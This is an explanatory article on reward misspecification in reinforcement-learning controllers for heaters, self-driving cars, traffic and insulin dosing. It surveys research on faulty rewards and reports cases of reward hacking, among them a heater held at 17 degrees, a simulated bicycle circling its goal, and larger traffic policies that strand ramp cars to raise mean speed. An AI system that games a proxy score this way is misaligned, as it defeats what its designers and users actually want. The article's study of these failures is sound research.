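# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning controllers for physical systems

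## The parts of a learned controller and how each can fail

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula called the reward function scores the outcome, and training adjusts the program to raise its total score. Engineers have used it to make controllers for cars, drones, robot arms, heating systems and the magnetic coils of fusion devices. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward function differs from what people want from the machine in a way that changes which behaviour scores best. A machine may behave badly because it has learned the wrong task well or because of an ordinary engineering problem, such as a faulty sensor, and the two can look alike from the outside.

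A room heater is enough to show every part of such a controller, and its sums are short.

### The control loop

Engineers use the word plant for the physical system under control. Here the plant is a room with an electric heater. A common one-line model, which Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give in a review of building control, treats the room as a single store of heat with a leak:

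C · dT/dt = (O − T) / R + P

T is the room temperature, O is the outdoor temperature and P is the heater's power. C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, and R measures how well the walls keep heat in. The full version also includes heat from sunlight and people, which this example leaves out. In the example, C is 1 kilowatt-hour per degree, R is 10 degrees per kilowatt, and the heater's limit is 4 kilowatts. Once T has stopped changing, the heater replaces exactly the heat that leaks out, so P = (T − O) / R. When it is 0 degrees outside, holding the room at 20 degrees takes 2 kilowatts and holding it at 17 takes 1.7. These values are invented but plausible. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports fitted values of 2.04 degrees per kilowatt and 6.5 kilowatt-hours per degree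 for a 208-square-metre detached house in Indiana. A whole house should leak and store more heat than one room, so its R should be lower and its C higher.

Sensors measure something about the plant, in this case the air temperature at one point on a wall. The quantity that matters may lie elsewhere or have no sensor, so many controllers include a state estimator, a component that infers hidden quantities from the readings. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compares controllers in a simulated house. One of them has a Kalman filter, which corrects a model's prediction with each new measurement. The filter estimates the temperatures of the walls, the floor and the building's mass from the air temperature and the heat pump's output.

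The policy is the rule that turns readings and estimates into a command, such as "2 kilowatts". In the controllers discussed here, it is usually a neural network. Actuators (a switch, a valve, a motor) carry out the command, the plant responds, and the sensors take new readings. In the simulated house, this loop repeated every 15 minutes.

### Reward, return and the critic

Training adds a reward function and, in many methods, a critic. The reward function gives each time step a score. For the heater, let the score for an hour be

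r = −(T − 20)² − w · P

so that the room loses the square of its temperature error, plus w points for every kilowatt the heater draws. Twenty degrees is the conventional winter setting in Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues' review. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for building controllers, uses a reward of the same shape and notes that performance is highly sensitive to the weights.

The true reward is the score that reflects what the occupants want, whether or not anyone writes it down. The proxy reward is the formula that training uses in its place. Suppose w = 2 reflects what the occupants want. Substituting P = (T − O) / R into the reward formula gives a best steady temperature of 20 − w/(2R), or 20 − w/20 in this room. With w = 2 that is 19.9 degrees, which is close enough to treat as 20 in the rest of the example. Designers often add a shaping reward, which gives extra points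 to guide learning but does not measure the outcome.

A policy that chased the best score for the current hour would never warm a room ahead of time, because the cost comes now and the comfort later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a run. In the standard form, which Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, sets out in a survey, the return from time t is

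Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards further in the future. Rewards count meaningfully up to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

The discount factor can do damage by itself. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, found that a widely used simulator of a Californian office building multiplied the training algorithm's discount factor of 0.99 by its own factor of 0.9. With five-minute steps, this shortened the horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes. With the same error, the heater's controller at 5 a.m. would count comfort at 7 a.m. at about 6 percent of its value, instead of the intended 79 percent.

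The value function gives the return to expect from a situation s if the policy stays as it is:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

E is the average over all random outcomes. The related function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Nobody knows these functions exactly for a real plant, so a second neural network, the critic, learns to estimate them.

The critic learns by comparing its own predictions one step apart. Suppose it predicts a return of −50 for the rest of the day. The room then holds 20 degrees for an hour, which earns −4, and the critic now predicts −40 for the remaining hours. Ignoring discounting, the new estimate for the whole period is −44, so the first prediction was 6 points too low and training raises it. The policy, called the actor here, learns from the critic: training shifts it towards commands for which the critic predicts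 a higher return. The actor's new behaviour produces new data for training the critic, and the two improve in alternation. The actor can therefore be trained on whether heating at dawn was worthwhile before the day is over, but it also picks up errors from the critic's predictions.

The critic is used only during training. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) took advantage of this in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*. Their actor had to be small enough to run 10,000 times a second on a fusion device, but the critic could be as complex as training allowed.

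### Where the reward comes from

Most of these controllers learn in a simulator, because a real building or machine is too slow or too fragile for millions of trials. The simulator holds the exact state of the simulated plant, and the reward function can read it directly. The heater's reward can use the true air temperature even if the policy receives only a noisy reading. Tracey and colleagues point out that their reward could include quantities that are hard to measure with sensors, and that the controller does not compute the reward once it runs on the machine. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes an exception, in which policies take the reward collected so far as an input and therefore still need a reward signal after training ends.

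Nothing calculates the reward when an ordinary policy runs on the real plant, so a fault there does not show up as a lower score, and the operator finds out only when a room gets cold. During training, the reward was calculated from the simulator's state, which is only as accurate as the simulator.

Training on the hardware itself removes the gap between simulator and plant but introduces another between the plant's true state and what its sensors measure. The reward has to be computed from those measurements. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a theoretical report that they later replaced, Everitt and Hutter (2018) point out that textbooks often define reward as a function of the state, but in the real world it always depends on some observation of the state. If the heater's sensor reads 3 degrees high, a room at 17 degrees reads as 20 and scores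 as perfectly comfortable, while a room at 20 reads as 23 and loses 9 points an hour. The sensor error makes the reward wrong, so training will steer the controller towards keeping the room at 17 degrees.

### Four causes of a room at 17 degrees

Suppose that the occupants arrive at seven on a winter morning wanting 20 degrees and find 17.

An energy weight of 60 instead of 2 produces exactly this room. The best steady temperature becomes 20 − 60/20 = 17, however cold it is outside. The optimum can settle at 17 because the error is squared, so each further degree below 20 adds a larger penalty than the last. With an absolute error, −|T − 20|, each degree below 20 would add one point to the temperature penalty and take w/10 points off the energy penalty, so the optimum would jump from holding 20 to no heating at all as soon as w passed 10.

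The reward for Liebeskind and colleagues' house penalized the plain temperature error outside a comfort band, and the weight multiplied this comfort term instead of the energy term. They trained two reinforcement learning algorithms at each of twelve weights and ran a conventional planning controller at the same weights. At the lowest weights, the best policy was never to heat, which left an average of 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort over a two-week test, against 59 for the standard thermostat controller. At the highest weight, the three methods' energy use differed by no more than 2 percent. The study covers one simulated building, but there the weight plainly mattered more than the algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) built protection into the reward by dividing the power term by a factor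 that grows with discomfort, so energy counts for less when the rooms are too cold or too hot.

Suppose the weight is correct and the policy learned its task properly in a simulator, but the sensor reads 3 degrees high. The policy heats until the reading is 20, when the air is at 17 and the heater draws 1.7 kilowatts. Changing the weight can't fix this, because the policy would stop at a reading of 20 even with no penalty for energy use.

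Real discrepancies are more complicated than a constant offset. When Manjavacas and colleagues moved their controller from a simulator to an occupied house near Madrid, the house had no sensors for two of its inputs, so they had to retrain it without those inputs. Readings of outdoor humidity and sunshine differed from the weather file used in the simulation. Indoor humidity jumped when someone showered and left the bathroom door open, which never happened in the simulation. The team changed the simulator to match the house and reports that the controller worked better afterwards.

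A third possible cause of the 17-degree room is the training data. Suppose the sensor is accurate and the weight is correct, but the coldest day in training was −7 degrees. Holding the room at 20 that day took 2.7 kilowatts, and the policy never learned to use more. On a day at −10 it sets the heater to 2.7 kilowatts again, although the heater could give 4, and the room settles at −10 + 27 = 17. The policy still works for every day it trained on. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a real case in the opposite direction, in which a controller with about a month of data from January and February failed on a much warmer day in March. Its developers retrained it on all the historical data they had. In simulation, *Counter-Dyna* (2026) found that a controller with ten weeks of training failed in the typical heating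 period. The Madrid house trial doesn't show whether its controller would have this problem, since it ran from 24 March to 5 April and missed the coldest months.

An error in the critic can also lead the actor to learn the worse plan. Suppose a room is at 17 °C overnight, the outdoor air is at 0 °C, and the reward penalises only temperatures below 17 °C until seven o'clock, when the target becomes 20 °C. The policy can warm the room steadily from five to seven, or start at seven and reach 20 °C at nine. Between five and nine, preheating uses 10.7 kilowatt-hours and waiting uses 10.1. At w = 2, the energy penalty is 21.4 points for preheating and 20.2 for waiting. Waiting loses another 6 points for the two hours below target, so its total is −26.2 and preheating is better by 4.8 points. If the critic overestimates the energy for preheating by 3 kilowatt-hours, it values preheating at −27.4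 points. Waiting then appears better by 1.2 points, and the actor learns to wait.

Li and Zhang report a fault of this type, but towards too much heat. Before training began, the standard procedure filled the controller's store of experience with 1,440 records from a fixed schedule that ran the heating water far too hot. The resulting controller cost $37.18 a day to run, 4.7 percent above the lowest achievable figure of $35.51. Starting with an empty store cut the cost to $35.57. They conclude that the old records had biased the critic towards hot water. The evidence for this bias is indirect because they compared running costs, not the critic's estimates, but the starting data clearly caused the higher cost.

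### Low return and bad reward

The scores at least partly distinguish these rooms, which the occupants cannot tell apart with a thermometer. Each row below compares the controller's score with what holding 20 degrees (or, for the critic, preheating) would have earned on the same reward.

| Cause | Score for what the controller does | Score for what the occupants want |
|---|---|---|
| Energy weight of 60 | −111 per hour | −120 per hour |
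| Sensor 3 degrees high, training in a simulator | −12.4 per hour | −4 per hour |
| Sensor 3 degrees high, training on that same sensor | −3.4 per hour | −13 per hour |
| No training below −7 degrees | −14.4 per hour | −6 per hour |
| Critic overestimates the cost of preheating | −26.2 over four hours | −21.4 over four hours |

The sensor fault in the simulator-trained controller, the missing cold days and the faulty critic all lower the return, but the reward is correct in each case. It ranks a warm room above a cold one, so any change that raises the return also warms the room. Such changes include recalibrating the sensor, adding colder weather to the training and giving the critic better data.

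With the heavy energy weight, the fault is in the reward formula, and the controller earns the highest score that formula allows. Going from 20 degrees to 17 raises the proxy reward from −120 to −111 but lowers the true reward from −4 to −12.4. This is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Better learning makes the problem worse, since a half-trained policy that happened to hold 19 degrees would score −115 on the proxy, and more training would take it down to 17. The only fix is to change the reward and retrain. The faulty sensor that was also used in training causes the same kind of failure, although the fault began in the hardware. Recalibration alone would no longer be enough, because the policy learned from the false scores.

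Everitt and Hutter express the relation as an inequality: with both scores on a common scale, a controller's value to its designer is at least the controller's own score minus the mismatch between the two. Raising the score therefore raises the guaranteed minimum when the mismatch is small, but even a high score guarantees little when the mismatch is large. The inequality gives only a lower bound, and they note that a weak controller with a poor reward may still do useful work, as the half-trained heater does at 19 degrees.

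The wrong remedy can also appear to succeed. Raising the target from 20 to 23 would bring the room with the heavy energy weight to 20 degrees, but the shortfall is w/(2R), which depends on the walls. If new windows doubled R, the shortfall would halve and the same controller would hold the room at 21.5 degrees.

In practice the causes of a failure overlap, and separating them requires tests that replace one part at a time. Mulayim and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning controller in the Indiana house for a month in early 2025. On a cold day it kept the house one to two degrees below the occupants' chosen temperatures of 18 degrees at night and 20 by day. The researchers attributed this to the reward's weight on comfort, which they had set by hand. But they also report other problems that could have contributed. The controller took its temperature from the return air duct while the thermostat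 used its own sensor elsewhere, the training data came from a single November with mostly constant settings, and the learned model of the house predicted that sunshine would cool it. They did not formally study how the weight affected the deployed controller, so their explanation may be right, but the trial does not show how much of the temperature shortfall was due to the reward.

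## Checking driving rewards without training a policy

A reward function is a formula, so people can use it to score good and bad outcomes before they train anything. For the heater with the heavy energy weight, scoring a cold room and a warm one is enough to reveal the fault. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) scored outcomes this way for self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and reconstructed the rewards from ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the designers. The article appeared in a journal in 2023, but the rewards in it date from 2020 or earlier.

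### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues look for eight problems. Any of the first four means that the reward is faulty, while the other four are warnings.

1. Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, and nobody has shown that the extra pay leaves the best policy unchanged.
2. Wrong order: people agree that one drive is better than another, but the worse drive scores higher.
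3. Wrong risk tolerance: driving scores higher than staying parked even at a crash rate that people would not accept.
4. Loopholes: a trained policy repeats some unwanted behaviour, and the same drive without that behaviour would score lower.
5. Missing outcomes: the formula omits something people care about, such as the passengers' comfort.
6. Redundant outcomes: two terms measure the same thing, as when a crash penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for a dented car.
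7. Trial and error: the designers adjusted the reward until their learning algorithm behaved well.
8. Incomplete description: the paper leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a run.

Only the loophole check needs a trained policy. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers who tune rewards by trial and error would have noticed them. Just one of the ten papers specified its task thoroughly.

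### A crash halfway or a parked car

To check whether each reward function ranks drives in the right order, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They presume that anyone would prefer the parked car. They estimated both scores for nine of the ten papers, because a collision appeared impossible in the tenth. The table shows their estimates and the score for a successful trip.

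| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing a junction with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, imitation before reinforcement learning | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, single end-to-end network | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving, separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
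| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Seven of the nine rewards, all except those for the crowd and the junction, score the crash above the parked car. (The article gives −515.71 for a crash in the crowd, but the reward formula yields −2,342, and only that number fits the article's later results.) In the reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, a metre of progress adds one point and a total wreck subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains in 0.02 millimetres. The scores are based on assumed speeds and distances and omit the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. Most of the gaps between scores are so wide that different speeds or distances would not reverse the order.

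### Kilometres per crash

Scoring a parked car above a certain crash is a low bar, because real drives carry only a risk of one. The risk check finds the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. Let p be the probability of arriving safely and G the total score of a drive. Driving then scores p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash) on average. Setting this equal to G(parked) and solving for p gives the indifference point:

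p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and deducts 25 points for a crash. Arriving scores 10, crashing halfway scores 5 − 25 = −20, and parking scores 0. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of arriving is 20/30, or 2/3, which means two safe trips for every crash. Those three trips cover 25 km, so any policy that crashes less than once per 25 km scores better on average than staying parked.

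The 25 km can also be found by dividing the 25 points lost in a crash by the 1 point earned per kilometre. This shortcut works only if parking scores zero. If the designers also deducted 5 points from a car that never sets off, the indifference point would drop to 1/2 and the distance to 15 km. A penalty for standing still therefore lets driving outscore parking at a higher crash rate.

The crowd reward was the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of 1.02 km per crash. The junction reward's was 0.11 km, and the other seven have none because even a drive certain to end in a crash scores higher than parking. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying a sober driver's risk by 37. A car at the crowd reward's indifference point would crash about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. None of the nine rewards required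 safer driving than the teenager's, although the racing game's reward was never meant to meet road standards.

These ratios imply about 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one. If a reward gives 1 point per kilometre, it would need a crash penalty of 75,000 points to require driving as safe as the sober teenager's, while a trip earns 10 points. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money so that designers don't have to choose such weights by intuition. Some of these monetary values already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

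### The car that will not move

A common argument for small crash penalties is that a large one teaches the car to stay parked. Suppose that for every 100 km it drives, a half-trained policy earns 100 points and crashes once. With a penalty of 25, it gains 75 points overall, so it keeps driving and learning. With a penalty of 75,000, it loses 74,900 points, so parking becomes the better choice, and a parked car gathers no experience to learn from.

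Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think the true reward should have a smaller penalty as a result. A penalty small enough that a poor policy still chooses to drive would be too small for a good policy, so it would have to rise as the policy improved. The true reward shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They recommend starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it in stages to its true value. They tested neither remedy and list a demonstration as future work.

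A later result suggests that the size of the crash penalty can matter less than assumed above. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a driving system whose reward comes partly from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. It reports that the car learned to drive safely even with a crash penalty of zero, provided that all reward stopped after a collision. Under that rule, a car already on the road gets more reward by driving on than by crashing, so a reward that wrongly ranks a drive ending in a crash above staying parked can still produce a careful driver. The wrong ranking is harmful when the policy cannot drive safely, for instance in severe weather, because the reward is still higher for setting off than for staying parked.

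### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Thirteen of the 19 surveyed papers clearly used shaping rewards, and two more arguably did. They penalised drifting from the lane centre, changing lanes or turning the wheel, or rewarded overtaking. The behaviour these rewards encourage usually goes with good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for fuel use could also discourage a sudden swerve or burst of speed, but people do pay for fuel, and with the right weight the penalty would hardly ever outweigh a collision. Lane-centring is different because nobody wants to give up any safety for it. The racing-game controller, whose reward included a lane-centre term, missed the best racing line because, as its designers reported, "the car will always try to remain in the track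 center".

One form of shaping avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the destination. The shaped reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything between the first and the last cancels. The total extra reward is

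γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless run, discounting shrinks the first of these terms to zero, and in a run that ends, designers can set the final potential to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every run from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of those runs and the best policy stay the same. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that in endless runs the full ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only among behaviours with the same distribution of starting states.

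An early experiment used a reward without this cancellation. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to steer a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts that the program learned to circle the goal indefinitely. Circling increased its total reward because it gained more by approaching than it lost by retreating. With minus the distance as the potential and no discounting, it would gain 10 points by riding 10 metres closer and lose 10 by riding back, so a full circle would add nothing. A lane-centre penalty doesn't cancel either, because the car loses points for every moment off-centre and gets none back when it returns.

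Potentials can be learned from recorded runs instead of written by hand. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) do this in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, and their recordings include runs by machines with sensors that the new controller lacks. Training simulated robots with this shaping led to better results than training without it. They note that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy.

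### Paying for value as if it were reward

Rewarding increases in value is therefore harmless, but rewarding value itself can be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues (AAAI 2026) show this with a three-state example. A machine spends most of its time waiting, which earns 0. At each step that it tries to move on, it has a small chance of succeeding, say 1 in 100. It then passes through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point, reaches a goal worth, say, 20 points, and returns to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

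Because the intermediate state leads to the goal, a designer might give 1 point for reaching it instead of deducting 1. The full cycle then earns 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. But staying in the intermediate state earns 1 point per step, nearly five times as much. The best policy on this proxy therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

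In the general version, the proxy is a weighted average of reward and value, with weight β on value. The same failure occurs however small β is, provided the goal is rewarding enough and the waiting state is hard enough to leave. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a machine can linger in useful but unrewarding ones. Van Roy (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* how even a careful designer can end up with such a mixture. People who compare two short clips of a robot tend to choose the one where it moves towards the treasure, even if it reaches the treasure in neither, and a reward learned from their choices will give the robot credit for the approach.

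### Tuning by trial and error

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues do not object when designers tune only a separate shaping reward, or when watching the car teaches them something about what they want. Otherwise, the reward may end up tailored to the algorithm and length of training they used.

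Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured this effect in a small grid world. A simulated creature has to stay fed for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The researchers trained policies on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the creature stayed fed. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. With one reward function, the creature stayed fed for an average of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps over training at a discount factor of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

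They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for this task. For 53 percent of them, the best policy under the final reward did not solve the task in every layout of the grid. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. The usual mistake was to rate each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up what a policy could collect by staying there. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and keep drinking. The study covers a single toy problem, and seven of the participants were undergraduates. But the task was far simpler than driving, and any of the algorithms on offer could have learned it from the true reward.

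### Putting a number on agreement

Manual checks depend on someone thinking of the right pair of drives. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no framework for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, and described them as hard to apply because nobody can work through every behaviour a reward might encourage. Other researchers have looked for a calculation that covers many cases at once.

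Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a distance between reward functions, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC converts both functions to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, then measures how closely their scores correlate across individual steps. If the correlation is ρ, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the correct one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in new environments.

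EPIC needs a correct reward for comparison, which driving does not have. The exact calculation also needs every possible step, so it is feasible only in small environments, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025). *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of results that policies can achieve. Two rewards can be close because they agree on steps that never occur or make no difference, even if they disagree on the steps that matter.

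Muslimani and colleagues replaced the correct reward with human judgements. In their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a person compares pairs of runs, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by return. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1. In their driving example, arriving scores 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of crashing therefore scores more than parking, at 9 − 5 = 4. Someone who would rather park than take that gamble agrees with the reward on five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67. This looks fairly high, even though the reward ranks a one-in-ten risk of a crash above parking, because the coefficient counts every disagreement equally. It therefore can't replace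 the indifference point.

The trajectory alignment coefficient seems to help designers. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The six who saw the coefficient after each change produced rewards whose policies landed on the pad in 63 percent of runs, compared with 20 percent for the five who saw only the returns. These averages are imprecise because the groups were so small (the standard errors are 18 and 20 points). Tuning was still slow, taking 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without.

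All these comparisons need recorded or simulated runs. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a way to build a reward without them. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, together produce a short list of measurable outcomes and a plausible range for each. The method then draws imaginary runs at random from those ranges, such as one with fast traffic and small gaps between cars and another with slower traffic and wide gaps. A judge picks the better run, and these choices determine the reward's weights.

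The results for highway traffic were mixed. With a language model as the judge, working from a realistic written description, the method reached an alignment coefficient of 0.95 when the true reward was the average speed of all vehicles. When the true reward balanced speed against safe distances, the coefficient was close to zero, while a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description reached 0.27. So the method failed on the version that involved safety, at least with this judge. The researchers have not yet tried it with human judges, who might struggle to compare runs that could never happen.

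### Driving rewards from 2025 and 2026

Shaping is still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists reward terms for speed, heading, jerk and smooth steering. It also lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would receive indefinitely. Of eight driving rewards published between December 2025 and October 2026, six clearly contain shaping, counting the *DriveVLM-RL* reward, though eight is too few for a survey.

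*Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) rewards the car for staying close to a path that stands in for an expert's. *REAP* (2026), on automated parking, includes a reward for overlap with the target space. If such a term rewards overlap at every step, a car could gain reward by lingering half in the space, the intermediate state in Marklund and colleagues' example. Rewarding only increases in overlap and penalizing decreases would prevent this. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) labels one term as shaping, which most of the papers in the 2021 survey did not do. But the term penalizes the car at every step for departing from a rule of thumb, so it isn't potential-based. The paper also limits the reward for each step to between −20 and 50 points,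 so a single very good step can outweigh a crash, however large the crash penalty.

The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a lane-centre penalty, a term for distance along the lane and a term for speed. Speed summed over equal time steps is proportional to distance, so on a straight road the last two terms reward the same progress, and the crash penalty has to outweigh their sum. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises each car by the square of the difference between its speed and 15 metres per second. Before weighting, a stationary car loses 225 points per step, as much as one going at 30 metres per second, even if it has stopped to avoid something.

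Two of the recent papers include enough numbers for the risk check. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) train many cars together and reward each waypoint with 0.25 points. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second the largest possible penalty is 2 points, which a car recovers by reaching eight waypoints. When C is near zero, there is almost no penalty for a crash. The leniency is partly deliberate, since the researchers wanted a varied population of drivers and the policy receives its weights as inputs, but even the strictest setting is far more lenient than human standards.

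*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A stretch with a collision, or with the car more than half a metre off the drivable area, scores −5. Any other stretch earns the discounted sum of 32 step rewards, which is 27.5 if every step earns 1 point. Standing still earns 0, so within one stretch it correctly ranks below perfect driving and above a crash. Over a longer drive, the reward can wrongly rank crashing above standing still, because one perfect stretch outweighs five crashes. A car that drives perfectly until it crashes outscores one that stands still as long as more than about 15 percent (5/32.5) of stretches end safely. Training gives no credit for anything after a crash and separately penalises behaviour that strays from recorded driving, so the resulting policy may be much safer than the reward alone requires.

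## Proxy and true reward in simulated traffic and insulin dosing

A policy trained on a faulty driving reward can still drive carefully, so measuring the harm a faulty reward causes requires training policies on it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in simulators in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For each task, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, trained policies on a proxy alone, and then scored them on both the proxy and the true reward.

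### Nine proxies in four simulators

The simulators covered road traffic, insulin dosing, a city's response to COVID-19 and the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for them, each with one of three errors. A proxy with the wrong weights counts the right things in the wrong proportion, for example by penalizing acceleration too lightly. A proxy with the wrong measure tracks a different quantity that seems to express the same aim, such as speed instead of travel time. A proxy with too narrow a scope covers only part of the system. For example, a city that measures speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

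| Proxy | Error | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: acceleration costs too little | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Traffic: lane changes cost too little | Wrong weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic: mean speed replaces commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic: speed counts only near the merge | Too narrow a scope | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin: health risk replaces treatment cost | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

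Only one of the four proxies for COVID-19 and Atari lowered the true reward. That proxy left out political cost, and larger policy networks trained on it imposed restrictions before the public could see much illness. In all, five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them suddenly. Three of the four proxies with wrong measures lowered it, compared with one of the four with wrong weights. Nine cases are too few to conclude that wrong weights are usually safe, and the heater with the heavy energy weight failed solely because of that weight.

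These counts come from experiments in which Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks tended to get more proxy reward and, in the five failures, less true reward. In the sudden cases, which they call phase transitions, the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain network size, so extrapolating from smaller policies would have given little warning of the change.

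They also varied training time, the precision of the controls and the quality of the observations. Longer training on the Atari game first raised the true reward and then lowered it, with a type of proxy that they count as harmless. Finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the COVID-19 simulator. In both cases the proxy reward stayed roughly level instead of rising, so these results are weaker evidence of reward hacking.

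### The car that stops on the ramp

In the motorway case, cars on a ramp have to merge into faster traffic. The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes a car speed up towards its preferred speed and brake as it closes on the car ahead. The policy sets the acceleration of the controlled cars, and receives the position and speed of each controlled car and its immediate neighbours. The true reward penalises commute time and acceleration. The proxy also penalises acceleration, but it rewards a higher mean speed across all cars instead of penalising commute time.

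With smaller policies, the controlled cars merged and slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger policies stopped the controlled cars so that they never merged. The motorway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so the mean speed rose while the people on the ramp remained stuck there.

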